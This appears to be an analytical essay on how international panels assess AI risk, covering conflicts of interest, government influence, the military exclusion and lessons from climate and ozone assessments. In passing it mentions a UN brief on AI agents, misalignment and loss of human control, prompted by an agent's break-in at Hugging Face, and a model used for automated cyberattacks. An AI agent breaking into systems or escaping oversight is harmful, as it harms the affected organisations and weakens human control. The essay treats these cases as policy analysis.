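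A list of evidence gaps can partly make up for skewed funding, since it is the one part of an assessment that covers studies nobody has funded. The UN Panel's list includes the environmental impact of AI. The panel found no standard way to measure and report energy use, water use and waste over a system's whole life. Companies could supply many of those figures, but the first company to publish unfavorable ones would mainly damage its own reputation.

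### Evidence that only companies have

According to the UN Panel, companies know much more about their systems than anyone else does, and they largely design the tests of those systems themselves. Apart from some disclosures required by law, government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Several leading developers have held back models that exceeded their risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves, and no outsider verifies them in a standard way.

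Tucker and colleagues reply that the Panel then relies on evidence from developers, or from organisations close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this. Two of the Panel's headline numbers are examples. One comes from FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to create. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and answers. The other comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. For these scores the Panel cites Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers and is 49 percent owned by Meta.

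These connections should be disclosed next to the scores, but they do not overturn the finding that AI is improving quickly. The Panel also bases that finding on gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems were new, and its figure for how fast AI agents are progressing comes from METR, a nonprofit. An undisclosed connection matters more when a finding has no second source.

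Evidence of danger often comes from AI developers themselves. The Singapore Consensus relies on Anthropic's account of how attackers used its model for largely automated cyberattacks, and on several developers' statements that their tests could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. A company might play down such results to avoid regulation, or exaggerate them because a dangerous model sounds powerful. Without the underlying data, outsiders cannot tell how large either effect is, or which is larger.

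Access to evidence also affects which questions researchers choose. The UN Panel gives the example of a small program that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. Building one requires access to the model's internals, so academics can do this with models whose weights anyone can download, but with closed models only if the companies give them access. Results from downloadable models may not carry over to the most capable systems, where they would matter most. Usage data pose a similar difficulty, because developers have no common standard for analysing how people use AI while protecting their privacy.

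The Singapore Consensus makes secure access for outside evaluators a priority in every area it covers. This may be among the most useful priorities for a funder to support, because it would make many other studies possible. But a funder can pay only for the secure computers and the researchers' time, and the company still has to connect its model.

### Does agreement among competitors favour cheap research?

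The Singapore Consensus argues that competitors should cooperate in "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers can share with little risk to themselves. Its examples include some verification methods, standards for managing risk, and ways of evaluating dangerous abilities. It compares this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on aviation safety. Every company suffers if one company's accident frightens the public, so all of them gain from preventing such accidents.

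The argument is sound as far as it goes, but research that is cheap for every company need not be the research that the public needs most. Take three possible topics and two companies, with invented numbers for what each would gain or lose:

| Research topic | Benefit to the public | Effect on company A | Effect on company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common format for reporting incidents | 10 | +1 | +1 |
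| A comparison of how often each company's safeguards fail | 30 | +2 | −2 |
| Whether features that keep people chatting harm them | 40 | −1 | −1 |

If both companies must accept a topic, it gets onto the list only when neither would lose from it. Only the common format meets this condition, and it provides 10 of the 80 possible units of public benefit. Company A would support the comparison because it expects to win. Competition does not help with the third topic, since both companies would lose from it.

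The Singapore Consensus says it covers areas where the parties compete as well as areas of mutual interest. Its list includes several topics that could be expensive for companies, such as real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health, in which products would reach users gradually, as in drug testing. It also includes tests, before a developer releases a model's weights, of how far someone could retrain the model for harm, and systems for telling outside authorities about certain models used inside a company. The inclusion of these topics is decent evidence that the companies' staff did not have a simple veto.

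This evidence is not conclusive, because supporting a research topic commits a company to much less than accepting the results does. A company scientist can sincerely want a better test of dangerous abilities, while the company's lawyers later refuse to let outsiders run it. Comparing successive drafts would be a better check. If topics that would burden companies disappeared or became vaguer from one round of comments to the next, while less burdensome topics survived, the worry about commercial influence would be justified.

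The aviation comparison also leaves out the regulators, who can ground an aircraft. In 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the US aviation regulator about the aircraft's flight-control software. Disclosing the information would have helped everyone who flew, but it risked making pilot training more expensive and the aircraft less attractive to buyers. Manufacturers readily share safety lessons when doing so costs them little. Regulators have to compel them to share the rest, which no scientific panel has the power to do.

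### How older bodies handle conflicts

The older assessment bodies have tried everything from welcoming industry experts to keeping them out of the final judgement.

The panel that advises governments on ozone-safe technology has always relied on engineers from industry. In the late 1980s, few other people knew whether a factory could clean circuit boards without ozone-depleting solvents. Members declare their interests, and the Montreal Protocol's secretariat publishes the declarations. The companies' differing interests also helped, because an electronics firm that had already switched could contradict a manufacturer of an old chemical who said that no substitute would work. The closest equivalent in AI would be experts from hospitals, banks and other buyers of AI systems, who would want to know when a product is unsafe.

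At IARC, an expert with a relevant conflict of interest can attend a meeting as an "invited specialist" and answer questions, but may not draft the text on cancer data or take part in the final evaluation. IARC applies this rule to experts with ties to advocacy groups as well as to industry. When it assessed the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, it made Christopher Portier an invited specialist because he worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group.

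The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy until 2011. A review by the world's science academies recommended one in 2010, after an error about Himalayan glaciers and criticism of the chair's advisory work for companies. Authors now disclose their interests confidentially to the IPCC, where a committee handles conflicts. The policy distinguishes a conflict from a *bias*, meaning a strongly held point of view. The IPCC manages bias by putting people with different views on the same team.

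In May 2011 the IPCC announced that renewable sources could supply close to 80 percent of the world's energy by 2050. The figure came from a scenario that the campaign group Greenpeace had helped to produce. Sven Teske of Greenpeace, one of the scenario's developers, was also a lead author of the chapter that assessed it. The scenario may have been good, but the IPCC should have told readers about the connection instead of leaving critics to reveal it.

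IPBES's first assessment, on pollinators, included scientists from Bayer and Syngenta, which both make insecticides that may harm bees. In 2014, critics objected in *Nature* that people with such a stake should not be lead authors. IPBES kept them and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in early 2015. The finished assessment still reported that insecticides can kill or weaken pollinators, so the two companies evidently did not control it. It is unclear whether a different team would have put the point more strongly.

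| Body | Role for experts with a commercial stake | Who sees their declarations |
|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Full members | The UN; the resolution does not require publication |
| Ozone technology panel | Full members | The public |
| IARC | They inform the meeting but do not evaluate | The public |
| IPCC | Authors, if the IPCC can manage the conflict | The IPCC, in confidence |

Tucker and colleagues also cite the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, and recommend that end of the range for AI. That approach would suit the UN Panel, which has only 40 members. Excluding everyone with a conflict would be much harder, because the Panel would lose several of the few members who know large AI developers from the inside. IARC's arrangement would keep their knowledge by letting Barral and Nickel, for example, explain how a company tests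 a model while others judge whether the tests are good enough.

### The remarks of 21 September 2026

A person's stake can reveal little about a particular opinion, as a public event in New York shows. A reporter asked members of the UN Panel about Jacob Coxon, a former employee of Anthropic and OpenAI, who had claimed earlier that month that the people building AI thought it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Barral of Google DeepMind answered that scientists should establish what they do and do not know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*.

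A cynic would expect a Google executive to say this. Chen (2026) reports in *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥*, an article in China's *Global Times*, that three days earlier Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero and called such warnings irresponsible. Both companies would lose money if frightened governments restricted AI.

But Ressa made a similar point at the same event, complaining that people describe AI either as the end of everything or as nothing to worry about, when the truth is "far more nuanced". She runs a news site and has spent years criticising technology companies. Bengio also warned against shouting and asked for a rational discussion of the uncertainty and severity of the risks. If anything, this runs against his interests, since his nonprofit, LawZero, might attract more money if people were more afraid.

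A remark is evidence of bias only if people who have a stake are more likely to make it than people who don't. If 60 in 100 company employees and 50 in 100 independent scientists would have said what Barral said, the remark is very weak evidence of bias. Ressa and Bengio agreed with Barral, which suggests that the two numbers are not far apart.

The agreement among Bengio, Huang and Barral is weaker support than it looks, because they had worked together for months and all benefit if the public trusts sober panels over alarming individuals. They also said different things. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the second. His view allows for the possibility of a catastrophe, which Huang's figure of zero rules out. Barral's remark falls somewhere between the two but is too short to place exactly.

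None of this settles whether Coxon was right about what people inside the companies believe, but an anonymous survey of their staff could test the claim. Whether fear is helpful is a separate question. A panel with a well-run conflict-of-interest policy would let Barral speak, print her employer's name beside her own, and base its findings on evidence that others can examine, without needing to guess at her motives.

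### Donors, critics and scientists with a programme

Philanthropists do not sell AI models, but they can also benefit from changes to a report's text. Omidyar's organisation campaigns for technology that serves the public and against the concentration of power in a few companies, and the UN Panel featured that concentration prominently in its report. The figures on computing power support the finding well enough, and the donation does not explain it. Omidyar still had a reason to welcome the finding, and the terms of the gift would show whether the donor had any say in the subjects the report covered.

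The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, has seven people in the Singapore Consensus's 2026 lists, more than any AI company. They include Max Tegmark on the steering committee and one member of the secretariat. One of the seven, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. The list includes his nonprofit affiliation but omits his investment in Anthropic.

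Critics have stakes too. Virginia Dignum, one of Tucker's co-authors, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and their article appeared in Tech Policy Press, which has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both facts in a few lines at the end, so readers can decide whether they matter.

Scientists' stakes in their own research are the hardest to handle, because the same work gives them both their expertise and their interest. LawZero is trying to build non-agentic AI that can act as a check on AI agents. The Singapore Consensus lists "using non-agentic AI systems as safer guardrails for agents" among its priorities for preventing loss of control. Bengio sits on its steering committee, with his affiliation listed as Mila, and Sam Ramadori of LawZero is a contributor. If funders follow the advice, LawZero is an obvious candidate for their money.

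Bengio presumably started LawZero because he thinks this research is important, and the same belief would lead him to recommend it to others. The same can be said of company employees, many of whom joined because they believe in what the company is doing. In the IPCC's terms, believing in a method is a bias, which colleagues with other views can balance. Running an organisation that depends on grants for that method is also a professional interest, even if nobody makes a profit.

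The non-agentic guardrails are only one of about half a dozen priorities under loss of control, and many researchers with no connection to LawZero might support them. A funder could check this by asking people who work on competing methods, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, to rank the options other than their own. If they still ranked the guardrails near the top, Bengio's stake would hardly matter.

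## What governments control

Governments also have a stake in an assessment's findings. A report on AI can embarrass a country's companies or help a rival in a negotiation. Governments can influence these reports more than companies or donors can, because they set up the bodies that write them.

Governments can control an international scientific body's *mandate*, its *scope*, its *secretariat* and the *final wording* of what it publishes. The mandate is the instruction that creates the body and defines its task. The scope is the range of subjects a report covers. The secretariat is the staff who organise meetings, handle drafts and manage the money. Governments can have a great deal of control over one of these and almost none over another.

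| | IPCC | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Member governments | UN General Assembly | Governments at Bletchley, then mainly the UK |
| Scope | Governments approve each outline | The members choose, within the civilian domain | The chair and writers |
| Secretariat | The World Meteorological Organization hosts it | A UN office coordinates it | The UK AI Security Institute |
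| Final wording | Governments approve the summary line by line | The members | The writers, under the chair |

### How governments approve an IPCC summary

IPCC authors write a long report, divided into chapters, and a short summary for policymakers. After several rounds of review, government delegates meet some of the authors, usually for a week or more, and go through the summary sentence by sentence. Each sentence appears on a screen, and the chair asks for objections. If a delegation objects, the authors may suggest other words, or the chair may send the dispute to a smaller group. A sentence stays only if no government still opposes it. But the summary must agree with the chapters, and the authors can refuse a change that the evidence does not support.

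Governments accept the chapters as a whole rather than editing them in this way, although the authors sometimes adjust a chapter afterwards to match the approved summary.

The summary of the volume that Hughes and Paterson studied went through this process in Berlin in April 2014. Several developing countries objected to figures that grouped emissions by countries' income, and the figures were removed. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had also cut about three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. The volume's chapters kept the material that was cut from the summary.

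Line-by-line approval of the summary probably affects ministers and journalists more than scientists, because researchers looking for open questions will read the chapter. Governments have more influence on research at the start, when they approve the outline, because they can deny a subject a chapter more easily than they can remove a finding from the literature.

Approval is meant to commit governments to the findings, but it does so only loosely. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C of warming. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the same report.

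The UN Panel's findings need no approval from governments or the UN. In the report's disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that it had "full discretion" over the content and that the report does not represent the UN's views. Panel members carried out the final check. According to UN Transcripts, Bengio told the General Assembly in June 2026 that each member could sign off on the text or have a disagreement noted at the end, and that nobody had asked for a disagreement to be noted. Governments received the report on 1 July, the same day as the public and five days before the Global Dialogue opened. Delegates therefore had no chance to weaken the text, but any government that dislikes a finding can truthfully say that it never agreed to it.

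### What the military exclusion leaves out

In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly limited the Panel's activities to "the non-military domain", so the July report does not cover autonomous weapons or any other military use of AI. Russia's delegate reminded the co-chairs of this limit at the June meeting.

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had to decide how far the military exclusion extends. They concluded that it also covers malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain. Their report lists chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors among its evidence gaps. The Panel can therefore consider a terrorist group's use of AI to make a pathogen, but not an army's.

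This distinction makes no difference for much of the research. An experiment on whether novices can carry out laboratory work with an AI model's help has some relevance to both cases, but it reveals little about a state weapons programme, which already employs trained biologists. Research on how much AI speeds up experts would be more useful there, but a funder working from the Panel's list would find no mention of it. The International AI Safety Report partly fills this gap because it is not bound by the resolution and covers biological and chemical weapons.

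Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons elsewhere at the UN, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They negotiate rules there, but no scientific panel reviews the evidence for them in the way the IPCC does for climate talks. Governments could reasonably have kept the subject out of a new body that needed support from rival military powers. Excluding it still hinders research, because independent scientists already find it hard to learn about military systems and now have one less authority telling funders what research is missing.

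The boundary between civilian and military AI will be hard to maintain, because the same AI agent can break into a company's servers or a defence ministry's. In its press release on the September brief about OpenAI's agents, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The incident in the brief was plainly civilian. If the next one involves an army's network, the panel's members will have to decide whether they may study it.

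### The link that developing countries wanted

The Panel's independence from governments was one of the most disputed points when states negotiated the resolution. Tony Oweke, who represented the developing countries' bloc, describes the dispute in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The bloc wanted governments to have a "tenuous link" to the Panel, so they could give guidance on its administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any possible channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the Panel should be independent of the big technology companies.

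Oweke was on one side of the disagreement, so the other side might describe its position differently. Still, it is easy to see why they disagreed. A country with several large AI companies and well-funded universities can influence the science without a seat on a committee, while a country with neither may see a formal link to the Panel as its only way to get its questions studied.

The richer countries largely prevailed. Governments may nominate candidates and question the co-chairs, but they have no committee that directs the Panel. They can still make requests, and they made many at the June meeting. The EU proposed nine subjects for thematic briefs, including education, cybersecurity and malicious use by non-state actors. India wanted AI's benefits to developing countries to get as much attention as its risks. Nepal asked about powering AI with renewable energy, and the United Arab Emirates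 asked about people with disabilities.

Two governments asked directly about research priorities. According to UN Transcripts, Indonesia asked how the Panel identifies the most important unanswered scientific questions, especially those that matter to developing countries. Britain asked how the Panel would rank research questions over its three-year term. The questions came only 12 days before the Panel published its report, so the 2027 report will be a better test of whether members respond.

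The choice of loss of control for the first brief suggests that the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI do not simply follow governments' instructions. In July the Panel listed several subjects it planned to cover in briefs, including the environment, child safety and financial markets. Loss of control was not on that list or on the EU's, although the EU's "recent developments in AI" is broad enough to include it. The members changed their plans after the break-in at Hugging Face. But the July report also says that the Panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", which gives governments something close to the link that the richer ones had resisted.

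### Who runs the secretariats

A secretariat can influence a report without writing any of its findings. Its staff arrange the meetings, circulate the drafts and often combine notes from several groups into one readable text. Members with full-time jobs elsewhere have little time to revise a draft and will usually accept a sensible one.

Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and sometimes lobby governments or interpret rules to suit themselves. Governments therefore wanted UN staff to provide only administrative and logistical help. Governments were also unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and hoped to draw on a working group of many agencies instead.

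The resulting compromise was fairly favorable to the digital office. The office coordinates the secretariat and, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, handles support, fundraising and communications. Nine rapporteurs came from five other parts of the UN, including three from UNESCO. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. They answer to the Panel on the text's substance and language and to the university on administrative matters, an arrangement meant to protect the Panel's independence.

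One passage in the July report shows why such protection matters. The members describe regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists as critical, and call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting them. The UN would gain from hosting these talks, and its staff helped to prepare the text. The members may well be right, though, since the UN is the only forum that includes every country.

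The secretariat of the International AI Safety Report is in the British government's AI Security Institute. In February 2025 ministers changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The first full edition of the report, published a month earlier, had a section on bias, but the 2026 edition did not.

This is only weak evidence of interference, because sections on privacy, copyright and the environment disappeared at the same time, and ministers had not singled those out. The writers say they were concentrating on emerging risks, partly to complement the UN Panel, and this explanation accounts for all the changes.

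### American opposition

In February 2026, 117 countries voted for the Panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not take part, so the countries in favour made up about 97% of those that took part but 61% of the full membership.

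The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, and that it should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

This is wrong as a description of the Panel's powers, because the Panel cannot regulate anything, but it is more reasonable as a prediction. The Panel reports to the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss what to do, and a government that does not want international rules on AI has reason to oppose the body that supplies the evidence for them. Six months earlier, however, the United States had let the resolution that created the Panel pass by consensus.

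The US government withdrew its backing from the International AI Safety Report. The January 2025 edition listed an adviser from the US Commerce Department, but the 2026 edition names no American nominee. *Time* magazine reported that, according to Bengio, American officials had commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version. *Time* could not establish whether they objected to the content or were withdrawing as part of the government's broader retreat from international projects.

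For research, losing American support is more serious than losing one vote. The UN Panel estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. American companies control much of the evidence that assessors need, and American agencies fund a large share of academic computer science. An official at one of those agencies would probably hesitate to justify a new programme by citing a panel the White House opposes.

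American scientists have not withdrawn, however. Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, formerly of the University of Colorado, sit on the UN Panel in a personal capacity, and Americans helped to write the International AI Safety Report. A researcher at Stanford can choose a project from either report without the State Department's permission. The opposition therefore seems likely to weaken the reports' influence through public funding more than their influence through scientists' own choices, although nobody has measured either.

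### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Political scientists have a standard account of why governments' involvement can both help and harm an assessment. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003) set it out in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, drawing on studies of how science had informed decisions about the environment and development. They argued that people act on scientific advice when they think it has three qualities:

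- *Credibility* means that the evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate.
- *Relevance*, which they called salience, means that the advice answers a question the decision-maker actually has.
- *Legitimacy* means that the process was fair and respected the values and interests of the people affected.

Inviting governments to edit a summary can make it more legitimate to them but less credible to scientists. Excluding governments can have the opposite effect, and the authors may then answer questions that ministers did not ask.

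In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Oweke contrasts credibility with legitimacy and does not treat relevance separately. His idea of legitimacy includes attention to governments' priorities, which Cash and colleagues would count as relevance. Specialists were already thinking in similar terms before the Panel existed. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) is subtitled "Balancing Rigor and Legitimacy".

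Keeping relevance separate is useful because in AI it depends so much on speed. Oweke puts the assessment cycle at six to seven years for the IPCC and three for IPBES. Even at the slower rate of doubling every seven months, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete would grow more than a thousandfold in six years. An outline that governments approved at the start would be of little use by the end.

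Approval meetings take up only a few weeks of those six years, and writing and review take far longer. The UN Panel saves time mainly by writing and reviewing less. Its thematic briefs are its fastest publications and, Oweke notes, receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The September brief appeared as an "advance unedited version", with corrected versions to follow. This speed makes the Panel's work more relevant but somewhat less credible, and its credibility will suffer considerably if a later version withdraws an important claim.

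The three qualities also depend on who is judging. Developing countries thought a link to governments would make the Panel more legitimate, while richer ones thought it would make the Panel less credible. Scientists looking for a research topic may not care which governments approved a report if its account of the literature is sound, but a science ministry deciding on a budget may care a great deal. A body can therefore influence researchers without influencing governments, or the reverse.

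Gaining legitimacy does not always reduce credibility. At the June meeting Britain asked the co-chairs whether they would publish their methods. Doing so would help scientists check the work and help governments see that the process was fair, and it would take little staff time. Cash and colleagues identified the trade-off as a common difficulty, but they did not provide a way to measure how much credibility a body loses for a given gain in legitimacy.

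### When does a description become advice?

The main limit governments placed on the Panel's wording is the rule against prescribing policy, but they disagree about what they want from the Panel. According to UN Transcripts, Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, asked in June whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped the report's recommendations would be practical. India, which had endorsed the bloc's statement, then warned the Panel against prescribing policy. The EU and Britain asked how the Panel's members would convey that a finding clearly called for action.

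Bengio answered that the Panel makes no recommendations because they would quickly politicise its work and make it harder to stick to the evidence. Ressa told journalists in July that the restraint was deliberate and made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. A reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release, and Bengio gave the same answer. The rule does not apply to António Guterres, who had opened that briefing by telling governments not to wait.

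The rule clearly allows findings, such as "Reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking," and forbids recommendations, such as "Governments should require incident reporting." Most assessment bodies also accept conditional advice, which leaves the goal to the government, such as "If a government wants to learn about accidents early, incident reporting has worked in aviation."

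By this test, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mostly kept to the rule in July. One of its lapses was to write that a "balanced approach" to governing AI would combine binding laws with voluntary measures. This is phrased as conditional advice, but it is a recommendation in practice because nobody asks for an unbalanced approach.

The September brief was a harder test, because the members thought they had seen a serious warning. In the summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that it reviewed approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers and issued no recommendations. The publicity was less careful to avoid recommendations. In the panel's press release, one member, Qinghua Lu, says that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop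 new ones". The UN's own news service then presented the brief as a call for action, and most people who heard of the brief probably heard that version, which Global Issues reprinted as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

A list of options can also steer readers by giving some options more space than others. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the members treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical problem and focused mostly on technical remedies. They wanted more emphasis on legal liability. The passages they quote from the brief do cover liability, along with the difficulty of proving causation and the possibility of losses too large for one firm to pay. The members expressed doubts about technical remedies too, writing that neither alignment nor technical controls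 are known to work perfectly.

The critics' alternative would have broken the rule more clearly. Tucker and colleagues argue that corporate misbehaviour is already sufficient reason to act, without relying on contested claims about catastrophe. That may be good policy, but the Panel could not have adopted a policy position as a finding. Their criticism of the choice of subject is stronger. By presenting the incident as a case of loss of control, the members made research on AI agents' goals look more urgent than research on why a company's security failed, although the press release names neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson.

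The brief comes closest to giving advice when it discusses uncertainty. The members write that no reliable estimate exists of how likely the worst outcomes are, but they decline to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Many readers will take that as an appeal to precaution, the principle that governments should act against a serious danger before the evidence is complete.

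The two claims are different, and a small calculation shows where they separate. A government that compares expected costs will buy a fully effective safeguard if

*p* > *C* / *L*

where *p* is the probability of the disaster without the safeguard, *C* is the cost of the safeguard and *L* is the loss it would prevent. For the $8 billion safeguard and $100 billion disaster in the earlier example, the threshold is 8 percent. Scientists can report that they do not know whether *p* is above or below 8 percent, and that their ignorance does not make it low. They cannot derive from this what the government should do. One country may decide to pay in case the risk is high, and another may prefer to spend the money on hospitals. A panel that chose between them would be prescribing policy, whereas one that only corrected the mistake of reading "unknown" as "small" would be doing its job.

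The rule is less clear about advice on research. Deciding which studies to fund is also a policy choice, since it commits public money and leaves other work unfunded. Governments asked for research priorities at Bletchley but not at the UN, so a cautious member of the Panel might describe a gap without saying that anyone should fill it. The members mostly do this in the July report, although they write that the AI supply chain needs further investigation. If governments want the ranking that Britain asked about, the Assembly could request it as one of the new tasks the Panel has offered to do.

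## Whether climate, ozone and other assessments are a good model for AI

In December 2018, years before the UN Panel existed, Canada and France announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence modelled on the IPCC, and took the idea to the G7. The United States objected that such a body would be too bureaucratic and could hold back the technology. The plan turned into the Global Partnership on AI, which began in June 2020 with 15 founding members and worked mainly through expert groups on subjects such as responsible AI. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) lists the partnership among the promising channels between scientists and policymakers. But the partnership never assessed the whole field at regular intervals, and in 2024 it merged with the OECD's work on AI.

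The comparison with climate outlived the proposal. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, the 2024 Carnegie study, infer from climate change that a shared scientific picture is an important first step towards collective action. The IPCC gave governments a common account of a technical, worldwide problem, so a similar panel might do the same for AI. This follows only if AI resembles climate in the ways that made the IPCC useful. The argument needs at least five premises:

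1. There is a settled body of research to assess.
2. Outsiders can inspect the evidence.
3. The questions last longer than the reporting cycle.
4. Governments will accept the findings as common ground.
5. The assessment has influence by itself, without a treaty attached to it.

### How much research there is to assess

The IPCC's 2021 volume on the physical science of climate drew on 14,000 papers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with the relative lack of research on the risks of advanced AI, though that literature has grown quickly since 2023. The UN Panel's first report cites 386 works, but comparing it with the IPCC volume is slightly unfair because the Panel had three months and did not try to cite everything.

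A larger literature would not be enough if it measured the wrong things. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risk of AI-assisted attacks and of some kinds of loss of control. Most tests of AI models use simplified conditions so that others can repeat them, but a risk estimate also has to allow for attackers who change tactics and defenders who respond. No one can check such an estimate against past events, as insurers check flood models against past floods, because the catastrophes in question have not happened.

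The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007), an American review of eight assessments, found that the IPCC's method worked best where a field had clear boundaries and scientists and policymakers recognised the same questions. The physics of climate met these conditions, but the effects of warming and the possible responses to it were harder to assess. Most of AI safety looks more like those harder topics.

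However, the ozone assessments suggest that the research need not be settled. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet established what caused the hole over Antarctica. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that the hole did not fit the theoretical models and might have had natural causes. The National Research Council credits the leaders of the ozone science panel with getting reluctant colleagues to give their overall judgement, even where this went beyond the published literature.

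The fact that there is little existing research is a reason for an AI panel to help set the research agenda rather than only summarise findings. Ho and colleagues recommended that such a body organise conferences, publish research agendas and write a conceptual framework, as IPBES did, to connect scattered research. The IPCC had less need to do this because climate science was already a discipline.

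### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Any government with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide in the air, and scientists have done so continuously since 1958, but a few companies hold much of the evidence about frontier AI. In this respect AI is more like ozone than climate, because much of the expertise on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, belonged to the firms that made or used them.

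Outsiders who depend on industry for technical information can underestimate how much change is possible, as two studies from 1979 show. The RAND Corporation and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences each asked how far the United States could reduce its use of CFCs. Both relied on industry surveys and interviews, and the Academy's committee included a few industry experts. RAND put the largest possible cut at 25 percent, at any price, and the Academy put it at 50 percent. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Parson, 2002) points out that people who wanted deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut the industry. Yet within 15 years of the Montreal Protocol, the world had cut ozone-depleting chemicals by 95 percent.

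Some of that difference is due to inventions made after 1979. But the protocol's technology panel got much better answers than the earlier studies by having engineers from many firms examine each other's claims. An AI panel that only sent questionnaires to developers would repeat the method used in 1979.

### The arithmetic of reporting speed

The reporting cycles range from the IPCC's six to seven years down to the three months that the UN Panel took over its first report. How much this matters depends on how fast the subject changes. If some quantity doubles every *d* months, then over *T* months it grows by a factor of

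2^(*T*/*d*)

The table applies this to the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, using both ends of the UN Panel's range of four to seven months per doubling.

| Cycle | Doublings, one every 7 months | Growth | Doublings, one every 4 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven years (IPCC) | 12 | 4,096 times | 21 | About 2.1 million times |
| Three years (IPBES) | 5.1 | 35 times | 9 | 512 times |
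| One year (UN Panel) | 1.7 | 3.3 times | 3 | 8 times |
| Three months (UN Panel's first report) | 0.4 | 1.3 times | 0.75 | 1.7 times |

Suppose an agent can do tasks that take a person one hour. After seven years at the slower rate, it could do tasks that take 4,096 hours, or about two years of full-time work. At the faster rate, it could do tasks that take about a thousand years. The second figure is absurd as a forecast, and the trend may well slow long before then. But readers of an assessment on the IPCC's timetable could not learn from it which of the two rates AI was following.

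The length of the cycle also determines how old the evidence is when somebody uses it. If the evidence is *L* months old on publication and the next report appears *C* months later, its average age while the report is current is

*L* + *C*/2

The deadline for new literature in the IPCC's 2014 volume on reducing emissions fell about six months before publication. With a seven-year cycle, the evidence in the latest report is on average 48 months old (6 months at publication plus 42, half the cycle), which is 7 to 12 doublings. If an annual report's evidence is two months old at publication, its average age over the year is 8 months, or one to two doublings.

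Shortening the cycle from seven years to one cuts the average age of the evidence by 36 months. Shortening it from one year to one month would cut only another five and a half months and leave almost no time for review. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the older bodies' cycles infamously long but notes that they allow the extensive review that makes the reports stand up to scrutiny. The UN Panel already has most of the benefit of speed, so it might do better to spend any spare time on checking.

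A fixed calendar can also make reports too frequent. The National Research Council complained that the IPCC sometimes reported faster than new knowledge arrived, and that its reports took much of scientists' time away from new research. This problem could be serious in AI safety, where some of the people best able to fill research gaps are busy writing reports that identify them. Most of the experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that new evidence should prompt an update, rather than the calendar alone. Examples include the release of a much more capable model and a new kind of attack. New evidence can prompt the UN Panel's thematic briefs, as it did for the one on loss of control.

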